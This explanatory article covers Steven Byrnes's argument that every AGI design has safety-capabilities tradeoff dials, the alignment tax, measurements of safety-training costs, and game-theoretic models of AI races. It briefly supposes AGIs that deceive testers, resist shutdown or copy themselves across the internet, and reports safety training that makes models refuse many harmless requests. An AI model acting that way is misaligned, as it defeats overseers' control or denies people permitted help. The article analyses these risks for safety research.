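# Safety-capabilities tradeoff dials: Steven Byrnes's argument about AGI design and competitive pressure

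## What Byrnes argued in 2021

A safety-capabilities tradeoff dial is any setting of an AI system, or of its development process, that makes the system safer but less capable when turned one way and more capable but less safe when turned the other. Steven Byrnes used the phrase in a short 2021 post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, including long projects without human help. He argued that every AGI will have such dials and that some people will turn them toward the less safe end. Researchers should therefore judge a design by how much capability developers give up by keeping the dial at the safe end, rather than reject it merely for having a dial.

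Byrnes describes himself as an AGI safety researcher. He has a doctorate in physics from Berkeley and worked from 2015 to 2021 at Draper, a nonprofit research and development laboratory. He turned to AGI safety full time in 2021, the year of the post, working independently and later at the Astera Institute. Most of his work concerns AGI that would learn roughly as a human brain does, and how developers could make it care about people.

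Byrnes was responding to an objection that some researchers raised to proposals for aligning an AGI, meaning getting it to try to do what its makers want. The objection was that if a proposal has a dial, a setting that trades safety for capability, somebody will choose capability, so the proposal is doomed and the discussion should move on. Byrnes linked two recent examples, which he said fit "at least arguably". He accepted most of the objection, writing that dials "stink" and that he expected people to misuse them. But he argued that if every possible proposal has a dial, having one is no reason to prefer some other proposal, and the remaining questions are how bad each dial is and what would make it less bad.

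### Four settings

Byrnes gave four examples to support the claim that safety-capabilities tradeoffs are inevitable. The first is testing before deployment, which catches some but not all problems and uses staff, money and computing power that could go into training the next, more powerful system. Byrnes noted that some testing also helps capability, because the team learns how its system behaves. Up to a certain amount, more testing therefore improves both safety and capability. Past that amount, further testing still improves safety but reduces capability. A developer with no interest in safety would therefore still test, but would stop too early.

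His next example was keeping humans in the loop, which means that people pause the system to study it and approve its plans before it acts on them. An AGI that never waits for people gets more done, but less safely. Byrnes described the drawback of waiting as lost speed, though he also mentioned plans that humans "cannot understand". Reviewers can spend longer on a plan that is merely difficult, but a rule that humans must understand every plan forbids any plan that no reviewer could ever follow, however long the developer is willing to wait.

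Byrnes returned to the same setting in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announces a revision of a series he first published in 2022. There he challenged the idea that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, will be enough to keep AGI safe. He argued that an AGI that keeps learning as it runs would drift away from what its inspectors last understood. They would have to keep stopping it to look again, while "the more careless firm down the block" let its own AGI run at full speed.

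Another dial is the AGI's access to resources, such as unfiltered internet, money, and extra computers to run on. These let the AGI do more for its owner, but they also make a failure of alignment turn into an unrecoverable catastrophe more quickly and more reliably. This dial works differently from testing, because cutting off the internet limits the damage if the AGI's motives turn out to be wrong but doesn't change the motives themselves.

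Byrnes's last example was conservatism about laws and social customs. He wrote that we presumably want people to try to build AGIs that follow the letter and the spirit of both. But an AGI can interpret them more or less cautiously, and a highly cautious one will pass up some very good and effective actions along with the harmful ones.

These settings concern how people test, supervise, equip and instruct an AGI, whatever algorithm it uses. Byrnes therefore generalizes from his four examples to the claim that tradeoff dials are "inevitable", although Adam Shimi, who analyzed the post's reasoning, thought Byrnes had stated this last step more than argued for it.

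### Who chooses the unsafe end

The argument in Byrnes's post covers more than races between companies. Along with competitive people, he listed the ambitious, the optimistic and the desperate. He gave the most detail about the desperate: people trying to stop climate change, a parent whose child is dying of cancer, and the head of a failing firm who will otherwise have to lay off thousands of employees.

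These people would turn the dial for different reasons, so a remedy that works on one may not work on another. A competitor might accept a limit that also bound all its rivals. An optimist has no rival to worry about and thinks the danger is small. The parent may rate the danger as Byrnes does and still go ahead, because waiting also does harm, and for the parent that harm is certain. Some of these motives are admirable, which makes it harder to legislate against them.

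The argument also doesn't require most people to behave this way. Byrnes expected "a subset" to choose less safety and more capability, and catastrophic accidents to follow eventually, with out-of-control AGIs copying themselves around the internet. The unstated premise is that one badly set dial harms people other than the person who set it, however many other developers are careful.

Economists' standard remedy for people who impose risks on others is to make them pay. If researchers had to carry liability insurance, and premiums reflected the full cost to society of a catastrophic accident, then an unsafe setting would be expensive for whoever chose it. Byrnes pointed out that no such insurance exists, and he doubted that it would work if it did. A catastrophe might leave nobody alive to sue the insurer, or be too novel for anyone to know how to price it. If premiums were high enough to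 matter, research could move to a country that does not require the insurance, or continue in secret. This last problem applies to any burdensome rule that only some countries impose.

### The alignment tax

Byrnes compared dials by their alignment tax, an existing measure of the extra time, money, computing power or other resources needed to get a task done by a safe AI instead of an unsafe one. His percentages imply the formula (S − U)/U, where U is the amount the unsafe AI needs and S is the amount the safe one needs. The best case is 0%, where safety requires nothing extra. If people know how to build unsafe AGI but not safe AGI, there is no S and the tax is infinite.

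Byrnes credited the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AGI, by way of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the first recorded use to a talk that Christiano gave in August 2019, in which he described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and attributed the idea to Yudkowsky. (Many later papers use the same words for the drop in a model's benchmark scores after safety training. That is a measured training cost, and only one part of what Byrnes meant.)

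The idea goes back at least to 2017, when Yudkowsky wrote *aligning adds time*, though he did not call the extra time a tax. He was writing for people who agreed that alignment would not come free with intelligence but doubted that it would take much longer. He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, while the other cuts every possible corner. He claimed that the careful project would ordinarily take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. So if the reckless project needs two years, the careful one needs at least three. The two-year figure is the smaller one when the reckless project needs more than four years, so if it needs ten, the careful project needs at least twelve.

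Yudkowsky supported this mostly with examples from other kinds of engineering. NASA has produced almost entirely bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line, and much of the expense of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. These analogies make a positive tax plausible but don't show how large it would be for AI. His list of likely delays closely matches the dials Byrnes later described. It includes human reviewers who limit the pace of the whole system, keeping the AI off the internet, and more testing.

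### Two questions for a proposal

Byrnes asked two questions about any proposal that has a dial. The first is whether its tax is infinite, meaning that an unsafe AI could think of and carry out some plans that a safe AI could not, even with extra time, money and computing power. If so, the proposal has a capability ceiling, a level of ability that the safe design cannot exceed.

The second question is how low the ceiling is, since having a ceiling doesn't by itself rule out a proposal. Some researchers hope to bootstrap: build a limited AI that is safe, have it do safety research better than humans can, and use the results to build something both safe and more powerful. If the ceiling is high enough for this, the proposal is still useful, because the limited AI can help find its own replacement. A proposal "goes straight into the garbage" only if it has a ceiling and that ceiling is too low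 for bootstrapping. When the tax is finite, Byrnes sets no threshold and says only that a lower tax is better.

Byrnes's questions rule out some proposals, though fewer than the attitude he was opposing. One they might rule out appears in his revised series, where he considers building AGIs that have no preferences about the future state of the world. Such preferences give a capable AI reasons to gather power and resist shutdown, so leaving them out sounds like a safety measure. Byrnes thinks that an AGI without them "won't do anything of note", and that the next company down the street will build one that has them. He does not use the word "tax" there, but he is making the same complaint as in 2021, that the safe setting gives up nearly everything the AGI was for.

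He drew the line between a cost and a ceiling again in a reply to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who had asked whether alignment techniques would be competitive with unsafe ones. Byrnes wanted to know what "competitive" meant. Would Shlegeris call a strategy insufficient if its tax were 1%, or was the worry that the techniques would hit a wall? He himself had given up on a tax of zero, which he called "a pipe dream", for seemingly fundamental reasons such as people in the loop being slower and more expensive than no people in the loop. (In that reply he put the worst case at 100%, where the post has infinity. He meant the same thing by both.)

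### Getting everyone to pay

A low alignment tax helps little unless people accept it, and Byrnes wanted all the relevant actors to keep their dials on the safe setting at all times. This was a demanding goal, but he did not think it "utterly impossible", and he argued that three things could together achieve it.

One item on Byrnes's list is to make the tax as low as possible. Another is self-interest, because people who own an AGI want it to stay safe and under their control. He left the third item blank for specialists in AI strategy and governance to fill in with a coordination mechanism, a legal framework or "something-or-other". After a comment by Koen Holtman, he added that it would help if third parties could check the settings of the important dials.

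Christiano's work already contained a similar division. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *alignment tax* describes two approaches, which are getting people to pay the tax and reducing it, either by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing ones easier to align. Technical research mostly serves the second approach, while self-interest and the blank line belong to the first.

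Self-interest restrains only people who believe that they could lose control. In Byrnes's own examples, the optimist does not believe this, and the desperate parent believes it but has decided to take the chance. The item Byrnes left blank at the end of his list therefore matters more than its position suggests, unless the tax is so low that hardly anyone minds it.

In another exchange, Byrnes gave a rough idea of how low the tax would need to be. If safety requires 1% more training time, he wrote, maybe every organisation will accept that, since they have other reasons to want safe AI, such as legal risk, reputation and employees who care about their children. Asking them all for 100 times the computing power and three extra years of testing before deployment is "much less promising". He thought the size of the tax mattered however AGI arrives. If many organisations advance slowly side by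 side, each has to agree to the sacrifice, and they are more likely to agree to a small one. If a single project pulls far ahead quickly, only some contenders will have accepted the tax, and a low tax improves the odds that one of them wins. In that second case, a very high tax is survivable only if the careful project starts with an enormous lead. The figures are illustrations, and Byrnes did not estimate where the real tax lies between them.

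### What kind of AGI he has in mind

The four dials do not depend on how AGI works, but Byrnes has a definite and unusual view about that. In *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay, he predicted that AGI will come from an undiscovered learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human cortex, rather than from large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and coding agents. He guessed that one consumer graphics card might be enough to train it to human level, and that getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research, which a small group could do. He estimated that tens of thousands of actors could then train such a system from scratch, which would make the blank line much harder to fill than it looks in a world of a few giant data centres.

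Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence, so his is a minority position. He granted in an interview in early 2026 that current models are more powerful than he would have guessed beforehand, if forced to guess, but this did not change his mind. Byrnes (2026) says in *My AGI safety research*, posted on 4 December, that his main threat model is the same as in 2019 and that the brain's learning algorithm is "different from and more powerful than LLMs".

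He also thinks today's models are easier to align for a reason that will not apply to the AGI that worries him. They get most of their abilities by imitating human text, which in his view helps them follow instructions in a common-sense way but also stops them from figuring things out far beyond what humans already know. This is itself a safety-capabilities tradeoff, because the same imitation that makes the models safer also limits what they can do. If he is right, a small alignment tax on a language model is weak evidence about the tax on that AGI. As he put it in the revised series, "You can't extrapolate from one to the other". If he is wrong about the algorithm, the tax on today's models is much better evidence, but there would still be dials to set for testing, oversight, resources and norms.

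## Must every AGI design have such a dial?

Byrnes supported the word "inevitable" with four examples. In his analysis of the post, Shimi objected that examples are normally a poor way to show that nobody can avoid something, since whoever picks them may pick ones that suit the claim. He still thought that Byrnes had a decent argument but had left most of it unstated. The examples are places where a tradeoff can arise in any alignment proposal, rather than four particular proposals that have dials, because every AGI project has to decide how long to test, how often people may intervene, and so on.

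To complete the argument, Shimi borrowed a method from theoretical computer science. When researchers in that field want to prove a task impossible, they look for the most promising ways to do it and work out why each one fails. A counterexample to Byrnes would be a project in which even the most cautious people saw no reason to add more safety measures. Shimi thought this could happen only if further checks were useless or unnecessary.

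Further checks would be useless if, for instance, the AGI deceived people so well that no test or supervisor could catch it. Shimi replied that cautious people would then want the developer not to build or release the system at all. The developer would still face an all-or-nothing choice between safety and capability. Further checks would be unnecessary if even alignment researchers were completely certain that their scheme would work. Shimi called this "wildly improbable" and knew of nobody who expected it in the near future.

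He didn't present this as a proof, and saw no hope of one soon, because nobody can yet define the terms precisely enough. He also quoted the computer scientist Nancy Lynch, whose early intuitions about which way such a result would go had been wrong about half the time. He wrote that a critic could break the argument by showing that the examples all come from one narrow family of proposals, by finding a flaw in his replies, or by producing a counterexample of a type he had missed. The last option seems the most promising, because a safety measure could be useful and necessary but involve no tradeoff if it also made the system more capable.

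### Testing beyond the peak

Byrnes's testing example shows how much such a measure would have to do. Suppose a developer tests for *t* weeks, and let C(*t*) be the capability it ends up with, minus the work on its next system that the testing displaced. Because some testing helps capability, C rises at first, peaks at *t*\*, and then falls. If testing still makes the system safer at *t*\*, testing beyond that point trades capability for safety as long as it keeps finding faults.

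As an invented example, let C = 100 + 8*t* − *t*², where *t* is in weeks, and let the chance that a serious fault goes undetected be 40% × 0.8^*t*. C peaks at four weeks.

| Weeks of testing | Capability | Chance of an undetected serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40% |
| 4 | 116 | 16.4% |
| 5 | 115 | 13.1% |
| 7 | 107 | 8.4% |
| 8 | 100 | 6.7% |

A developer with no interest in safety would stop testing at four weeks. Testing for eight weeks would lower the chance of a fault from about 16% to 7%, but it would also lower capability from 116 to 100, its level before any testing. So a tradeoff exists, but the example isn't evidence that real tradeoffs are large, because the 16-point loss comes from invented numbers.

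However, a smooth curve is level at its peak, so the first steps past it sacrifice little capability. In the example, the fifth week of testing lowers capability by one point and risk by more than three percentage points, while the eighth week lowers capability by seven points and risk by less than two percentage points. Even a developer that cared only slightly about safety would test for longer than one that didn't care at all, and the hard disagreements would be about the later weeks.

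In both of Shimi's counterexamples, the risk has stopped falling by *t*\*. In one, the tests can't find the remaining faults, so the risk stays high. In the other, no faults remain, so the risk is zero.

### Safety that adds capability

In 2024 a group of alignment researchers argued that the alignment tax could be negative, meaning that safe AI would cost less than unsafe AI. They thought this would be even better than a tax of zero. Companies will pursue capability anyway, so a safety technique that also made AI more capable would spread without anyone having to persuade or compel them.

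Their main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that human raters prefer. OpenAI's GPT-4 was safer and far more useful than the raw model underneath it, and the leading companies all adopted RLHF to some degree, probably because they needed it to compete. The group also cited rewarding each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. They credited this method for OpenAI's o1 models, which did four times better on a difficult test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards), though a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it used the method. Their most speculative suggestion was to build concern for others into an AI's basic design, hoping this would make it better at cooperating and less dangerous.

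RLHF is a good counterexample to the claim that safety work always reduces capability. But commenters objected to using the raw model as the comparison. Raters usually reward answers for being both helpful and harmless. One commenter doubted that rewarding helpfulness alone would make the model less capable, and thought it might make it more so, since people often complain about refusals. Compared with a model trained that way, GPT-4 is probably slightly less capable because of its safety training. Another commenter noted that a model that ignores instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so the example partly counts the same improvement as a gain in both capability and safety.

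Another objection was that even if safety research improves capability on average, the easiest safe AGI might still be harder to build than the easiest dangerous one. This difference in difficulty is closer to what Byrnes meant by the alignment tax, and the success of RLHF doesn't show that the difference is zero or negative.

The group accepted that some tradeoffs would remain, but claimed that a good technique can shift the whole curve, giving developers more safety and more capability together. This is compatible with Byrnes's argument. In the testing example, a better method might move the peak from week four to week six and also raise it. Everyone would gain, but developers would still have to decide whether to test for a seventh week. A technique would remove the dial only if it kept adding capability until no more safety could be gained. None of the group's examples does this, and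 the group doubted that RLHF would keep working as AI becomes more powerful.

### What safety training costs current models

Nobody can measure the alignment tax on an AGI that doesn't exist yet, but researchers have measured the training cost on current language models.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied models already trained to reason at length before answering. After reasoning training, the average score of their main model, s1.1-32B, on three tests of mathematics and science rose from 40.8% to 63.4%, but the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully also rose, from 16.7% to 60.4%. The researchers then trained it on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour. When the examples were refusals with almost no reasoning, harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but reasoning accuracy fell to 32.5%, below its level before the reasoning training. When the examples contained long reasoning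 before the refusal, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but the model still answered 30.8% of the harmful questions harmfully.

That looks like a dial on which more safety means much less capability, and Huang and colleagues wrote that the tradeoff seemed "unavoidable" in a pipeline that trains for reasoning first and safety second. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, and left open whether reinforcement learning would cause the same loss.

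Later work suggests that much of the loss came from the training examples. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that models get worse when trained to imitate text unlike their own. In a smaller model, training on the blunt refusals cut average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the researchers had the model rewrite the same examples in its own words before training on them, accuracy fell only to 48.7%. This recovered about three quarters of the loss but lowered the average safety score from 99.5% to 96.3%. On another set of examples, rewriting recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy.

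Results like these make it unwise to define the safety tax as a sacrifice that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) does. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) took a better approach in *EvalSafetyGap*. Their review of 373 studies recorded how well each defence worked and any reported loss of usefulness.

Other researchers change the training procedure instead of the examples. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps, and a step that makes the model safer may also damage something else it has learned. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use a small set of general tasks to estimate which directions of change affect general ability. They then remove those directions from each safety step. If *g* is the original safety step and the columns of *U*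 are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the adjusted step is *g* − *U*(*U*ᵀ*g*). If the step is small enough, performance on the chosen tasks stays almost unchanged. The method doesn't guarantee the same for other abilities or for the combined effect of many steps.

On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary safety training cut the instruction-following score from 64.3 to 51.9, while the new method kept it at 64.0 with slightly better resistance to harmful requests. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score fell from 67.3 to 43.3 with ordinary training and to 57.7 with the new method, but the new method also lost some of the safety gain. In one comparison, the new method lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

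Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, apply a similar correction during reinforcement learning, but only when the safety step and the reasoning step conflict. They describe this as "effectively eliminating the safety tax", and their averages for general ability changed little, going from 45.9 to 47.4 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 65.5 to 64.8 at 7 billion, and from 73.4 to 73.8 at 14 billion. On the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the score on a test of general knowledge fell from 86.6 to 85.3. The small gains are weak evidence for a negative tax, because SAVeR² also trains on mathematics and programming problems. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained on the same problems but without the safety training.

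SAVeR² also makes the model refuse more harmless requests, which those averages don't measure. In tests made up largely of requests that look harmful, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless requests before SAVeR² training and 47.7% after. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3%, but also lowered the average safety score from 99.0 to 96.1. This tradeoff is a small version of Byrnes's dial for conservatism about norms.

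Safety training can also start much earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic stories, articles and papers about AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations. When choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action, the resulting model chose the misaligned one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the added text. On questions that none of the synthetic documents covered, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Average scores on seven ability benchmarks fell by two to four percentage points. The training runs were too expensive to repeat, so the researchers could not measure how much these results varied by chance. Their models were also much less capable than the leading ones, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

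These experiments suggest that the amount of capability lost to safety training depends heavily on the method and can be small. They measure only that loss. Months of testing may still delay a model that loses nothing on a benchmark, and requiring people to approve its plans or denying it internet access may still limit what it can do. These precautions are three of Byrnes's four dials, and better training methods reduce the resulting delays and limits only if they give people good reason to relax the precautions.

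Developers might reduce the cost of oversight by using it selectively. The forum post *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes keeping very expensive, heavily vetted AI systems for the few tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If 0.1% of actions cost 100 times as much and the rest cost the same, the total rises by about 10%, but at 1% of actions it roughly doubles. Developers would also have to recognise the dangerous actions in advance, which is hardest with an AGI that is trying to hide them. The post also counts developing frontier AI as a critical task, and a company may care more about delays to that work than about its average costs.

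### A tax that changes with capability

A design's safety tax may change as AI becomes more powerful, so Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) treats it as a curve instead of a single number. The curve shows how much a developer must have spent on safety to reach each level of capability, as a share of what it spent on capability. Some problems have a solution that is easy to reuse, such as fire-resistant materials in building, so the share falls once somebody has found it. Others, like computer security, keep requiring new work as the technology advances. Many are a mixture, requiring a lot of research early on and a small amount of work permanently.

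Cotton-Barratt expects the curve to have a peak, because a powerless technology needs little safety work and a mature one no longer needs safety research. Whether people can coordinate to pay the tax depends mostly on the height of that peak. He thinks a tax that never exceeds 0.1% would be relatively easy to manage, while one reaching 1,000 times the spending on capability would need very serious coordination. The tax may not fall to zero even at maturity, so a dial could still exist long after it stopped mattering much.

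Cotton-Barratt argues in *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024) that the peak for AI probably comes when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as smart as people would struggle to build their own base of power or run a leading AI laboratory in secret, which limits the harm they could do. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, it may have done most of the research needed to make such systems safe. In between, AI might speed up capability research much more than safety research, because progress in capability is easier to score. He was "not super confident" about this. The later decline depends partly on AI becoming good at the philosophical judgement that alignment may require. One commenter gave only a 30% or 40% chance that superintelligence would have enough of this judgement to avoid catastrophe unless developers made a special effort.

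If Cotton-Barratt is right, researchers could accurately measure the whole tax on today's models and still know little about the tax at its peak. The period of low tax could also be short, particularly if AGI comes from a new algorithm that improves as quickly as Byrnes expects. Cotton-Barratt writes that after a sudden jump in capability, almost all additional work might have to go into safety for a while.

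## Does competition push developers toward the unsafe setting?

A developer that put almost all its work into safety for a while would fall behind any rival that did not. Byrnes named competitive people among those who would choose capability, and several groups of researchers have modelled how competitive pressure works. A 2022 working paper by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe describes the safety-performance tradeoff model, which is similar to Byrnes's dial. In this model, each company has a curve showing the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system if no disaster happens, and so a better chance of beating its rivals.

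In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already found that when teams can get ahead by skimping on safety, the danger grows with the enmity between them and usually with the number of teams. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls competitive underinvestment in safety a "familiar" mechanism.

### A race between two labs

An invented example shows the mechanism. It simplifies a model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Two labs each have 10 units of computing power to split between safety, *s*, and performance, *p*. A lab avoids causing a disaster with probability *s*/(1 + *s*), and its chance of winning the race is its share of the two labs' total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1, but only if neither lab causes a disaster. The first lab's expected payoff is therefore

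*s*₁/(1 + *s*₁) × *s*₂/(1 + *s*₂) × *p*₁/(*p*₁ + *p*₂).

Suppose at first that each lab can choose only *s* = 5 or *s* = 3. The table gives a lab's payoff for each combination.

| | Rival chooses *s* = 5 | Rival chooses *s* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab chooses *s* = 5 | 0.347 | 0.260 |
| Lab chooses *s* = 3 | 0.365 | 0.281 |

The two labs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by choosing 3, whatever its rival does, but if both choose 3, each gets 0.281 instead of the 0.347 it would get if both chose 5.

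If the labs can choose any split, each keeps moving units from safety to performance until one more would lower its chance of avoiding disaster by the same proportion as it raised its chance of winning. For two identical labs this happens when *s*(1 + *s*) = 2(10 − *s*), which gives *s* ≈ 3.2. The chance of no disaster is then 58%, down from 69% at *s* = 5. Each lab still wins half the time, so neither has gained anything from the extra performance. (This exaggerates the waste, because the example gives performance no value except in beating the rival. Real customers also benefit from more capable AI.)

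The result depends on how much a small lead improves a lab's chance of winning. In the example, a lab with 7 units of performance against a rival's 5 wins 58% of the time. If winning depended on the square of performance instead, the same lab would win 66% of the time, the labs would settle near *s* = 2.3, and the chance of no disaster would fall to 49%. *Information Hazards in AI Races* reports the same tendency in a fuller model, where races decided by small leads are at least as dangerous as other races under most settings. So the pressure should be stronger if the first company to build AGI gets the whole prize than if several companies can sell similar products.

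### Spending a safety gain on speed

Suppose researchers make each unit of safety spending work twice as well. If the labs kept spending 3.2 units each, the chance of no disaster would rise from 58% to 75%. But safety is now cheaper relative to performance, so each lab cuts its safety spending to 2.5 units and spends the difference on performance. The chance of no disaster then rises only to 69%, because the cut in safety spending cancels about a third of the improvement.

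This is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Drivers may do it when they wear seatbelts, though usually not enough to cancel the benefit. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to turn the safety-performance tradeoff model into a web app, points out that competition gives companies a further reason to do it. In the original model, the added risk can cancel the benefit completely, so that AI systems end up exactly as risky as they were before safety techniques improved. The two-lab example can't produce this outcome because, under its formula, better safety techniques always leave some net gain, however far the labs cut their spending.

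In the original model, a safety gain lasts when companies have already reached a performance boundary, where any further performance is prohibitively expensive. The same happens in the two-lab example if neither lab can use more than 6.5 units on performance. Both will spend the other 3.5 on safety, because they have no better use for them. Doubling the effect of safety spending then raises the chance of no disaster from 60% to 77%, and the labs don't offset any of that gain by moving spending to performance.

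Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already pushing performance as far as it will go. Companies that care somewhat have held back, so they can push performance further when the danger falls. For them, a small improvement in alignment may not raise total safety, which starts to rise only when alignment becomes easy enough for them to push performance to its limit. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found something similar for rival states. When states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or even reverse efforts to make those technologies safer. In the safety-performance tradeoff model, a reversal requires restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation thinks it is highly unlikely in practice.

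This complicates Byrnes's rule that, for finite alignment taxes, "the lower the better". The rule assumes a fixed standard of safety. It holds if developers must meet that standard, because a lower tax makes them more willing to comply. But developers who choose their own level of safety may use part of the saving to go faster. Lowering the tax would still usually help, though a cut from 50% to 40% might improve safety much less than it seems to, and possibly not at all.

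### Fear of the disaster itself

So far the labs have lost only the prize when something goes wrong. Jensen and colleagues also include a separate loss from disaster, and adding one changes the example a good deal. If this extra loss equals the value of the whole prize for each lab, both settle at *s* = 5 and the chance of no disaster is 69%. If it is ten times as large, they settle near *s* = 8.2 and the chance rises to 79%, close to the 83% they would approach by spending almost everything on safety.

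If only one lab has this fear, at the level of one prize, it spends about 5.0 units on safety. Its unworried rival also raises its safety spending slightly, from 3.2 units to 3.4, because it no longer has to compete so hard. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, which uses the full model, reports the same effect on the rival. The chance of no disaster rises from 58% to 64%, but the careful lab's chance of winning the race falls from 50% to 43%, even if its fears are correct.

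Whether fear of catastrophe can stop a race altogether is disputed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it can't, because a catastrophe that would hit both rivals cancels out when each compares going first with waiting. Each is left with the fear that the other will get there first.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result with a model in which two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if this risk is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer stable and they stay near the safe pace without a government forcing them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can sustain itself, depending on what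 each firm expects of the other. Holding back is harder if firms can hide their latest systems, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Unlike the firms in this model, Byrnes's optimist does not know how large the risk is, and would keep racing when a better-informed developer would stop.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a related argument about countries. Advocates of racing assume that the payoffs are ordered as in the two-lab table, which makes racing the best choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing raises the risk of losing control of AGI, or of a war to prevent a rival from getting it, and that the winner may not dominate anyone. They grant that racing might be justified against an opponent certain to race, but they don't think such certainty is plausible, and they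 note that a country's own behaviour affects its opponent's.

### An experiment with human players

Models of a race rely on assumptions about how people will respond. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and observed what they did. The main analysis covers 338 participants, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units.

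Choosing Unsafe also raised a player's own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced half the maximum. A winner who suffered a setback lost everything they had earned in the task.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions in advance, and these failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest of which was imitation. When the race was level and a participant had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the participant would choose Unsafe next.

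The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, participants who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe than those who were ahead, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (*p* = 0.048 versus 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

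The experiment can't show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group without one. Unsafe also paid more in every round, so some people may just have wanted the money. The risk fell on the player who took it, whereas Byrnes is concerned about danger to everyone else. Unlike the participants, companies have lawyers, customers and staff who may object or leave, and they make decisions over months. Imitation seems the finding most likely to apply to companies, since they watch one another closely. It works in both directions, as participants were also more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had played Safe.

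### Can self-interest do the job?

Byrnes counted on self-interest for part of the compliance he wanted. The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* relies on it much more heavily. It predicts that market forces will keep people in control of advanced AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying.

The essay's best example is self-driving cars. Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads on safety, while Cruise and Uber were more careless. Cruise lost its licence and then shut down, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The essay argues that these companies failed partly because they were less safe. If AI customers and regulators behave the same way, a company that chooses a less safe setting will lose to safer competitors.

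But the example of Cruise's licence depends on regulation, which the essay accepts is often necessary. It describes races to the bottom on safety as historically "extremely common", citing steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation, and says that they ended once regulation made companies bear the cost of accidents. It also predicts that if people have to approve every action an AI takes, either they will approve actions without really checking them or a less safe competitor will win. This is Byrnes's point about humans in the loop. The essay proposes less burdensome controls, such as monitoring and automatic shut-offs, which would lower the tax.

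In the self-driving case, Cruise and Uber took their risks first and suffered the consequences afterwards. That order is good enough when an accident is local and a competitor can take over the market, but Byrnes was worried about a first accident that nobody could recover from.

Outside pressure for safety can also lead developers to choose the wrong measures. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes a developer who shares safety researchers' concerns but is rushed by a competitor from one who acts because others are pressing for safety. The rushed developer will choose the measures that reduce risk most for the resources they take. A company under pressure from regulators, the public or badly informed staff will choose whatever satisfies them, which may be quite different. For example, customers can tell that a chatbot is rude or unreliable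 far more easily than whether its maker could stop it from copying itself.

### What the companies did in 2026

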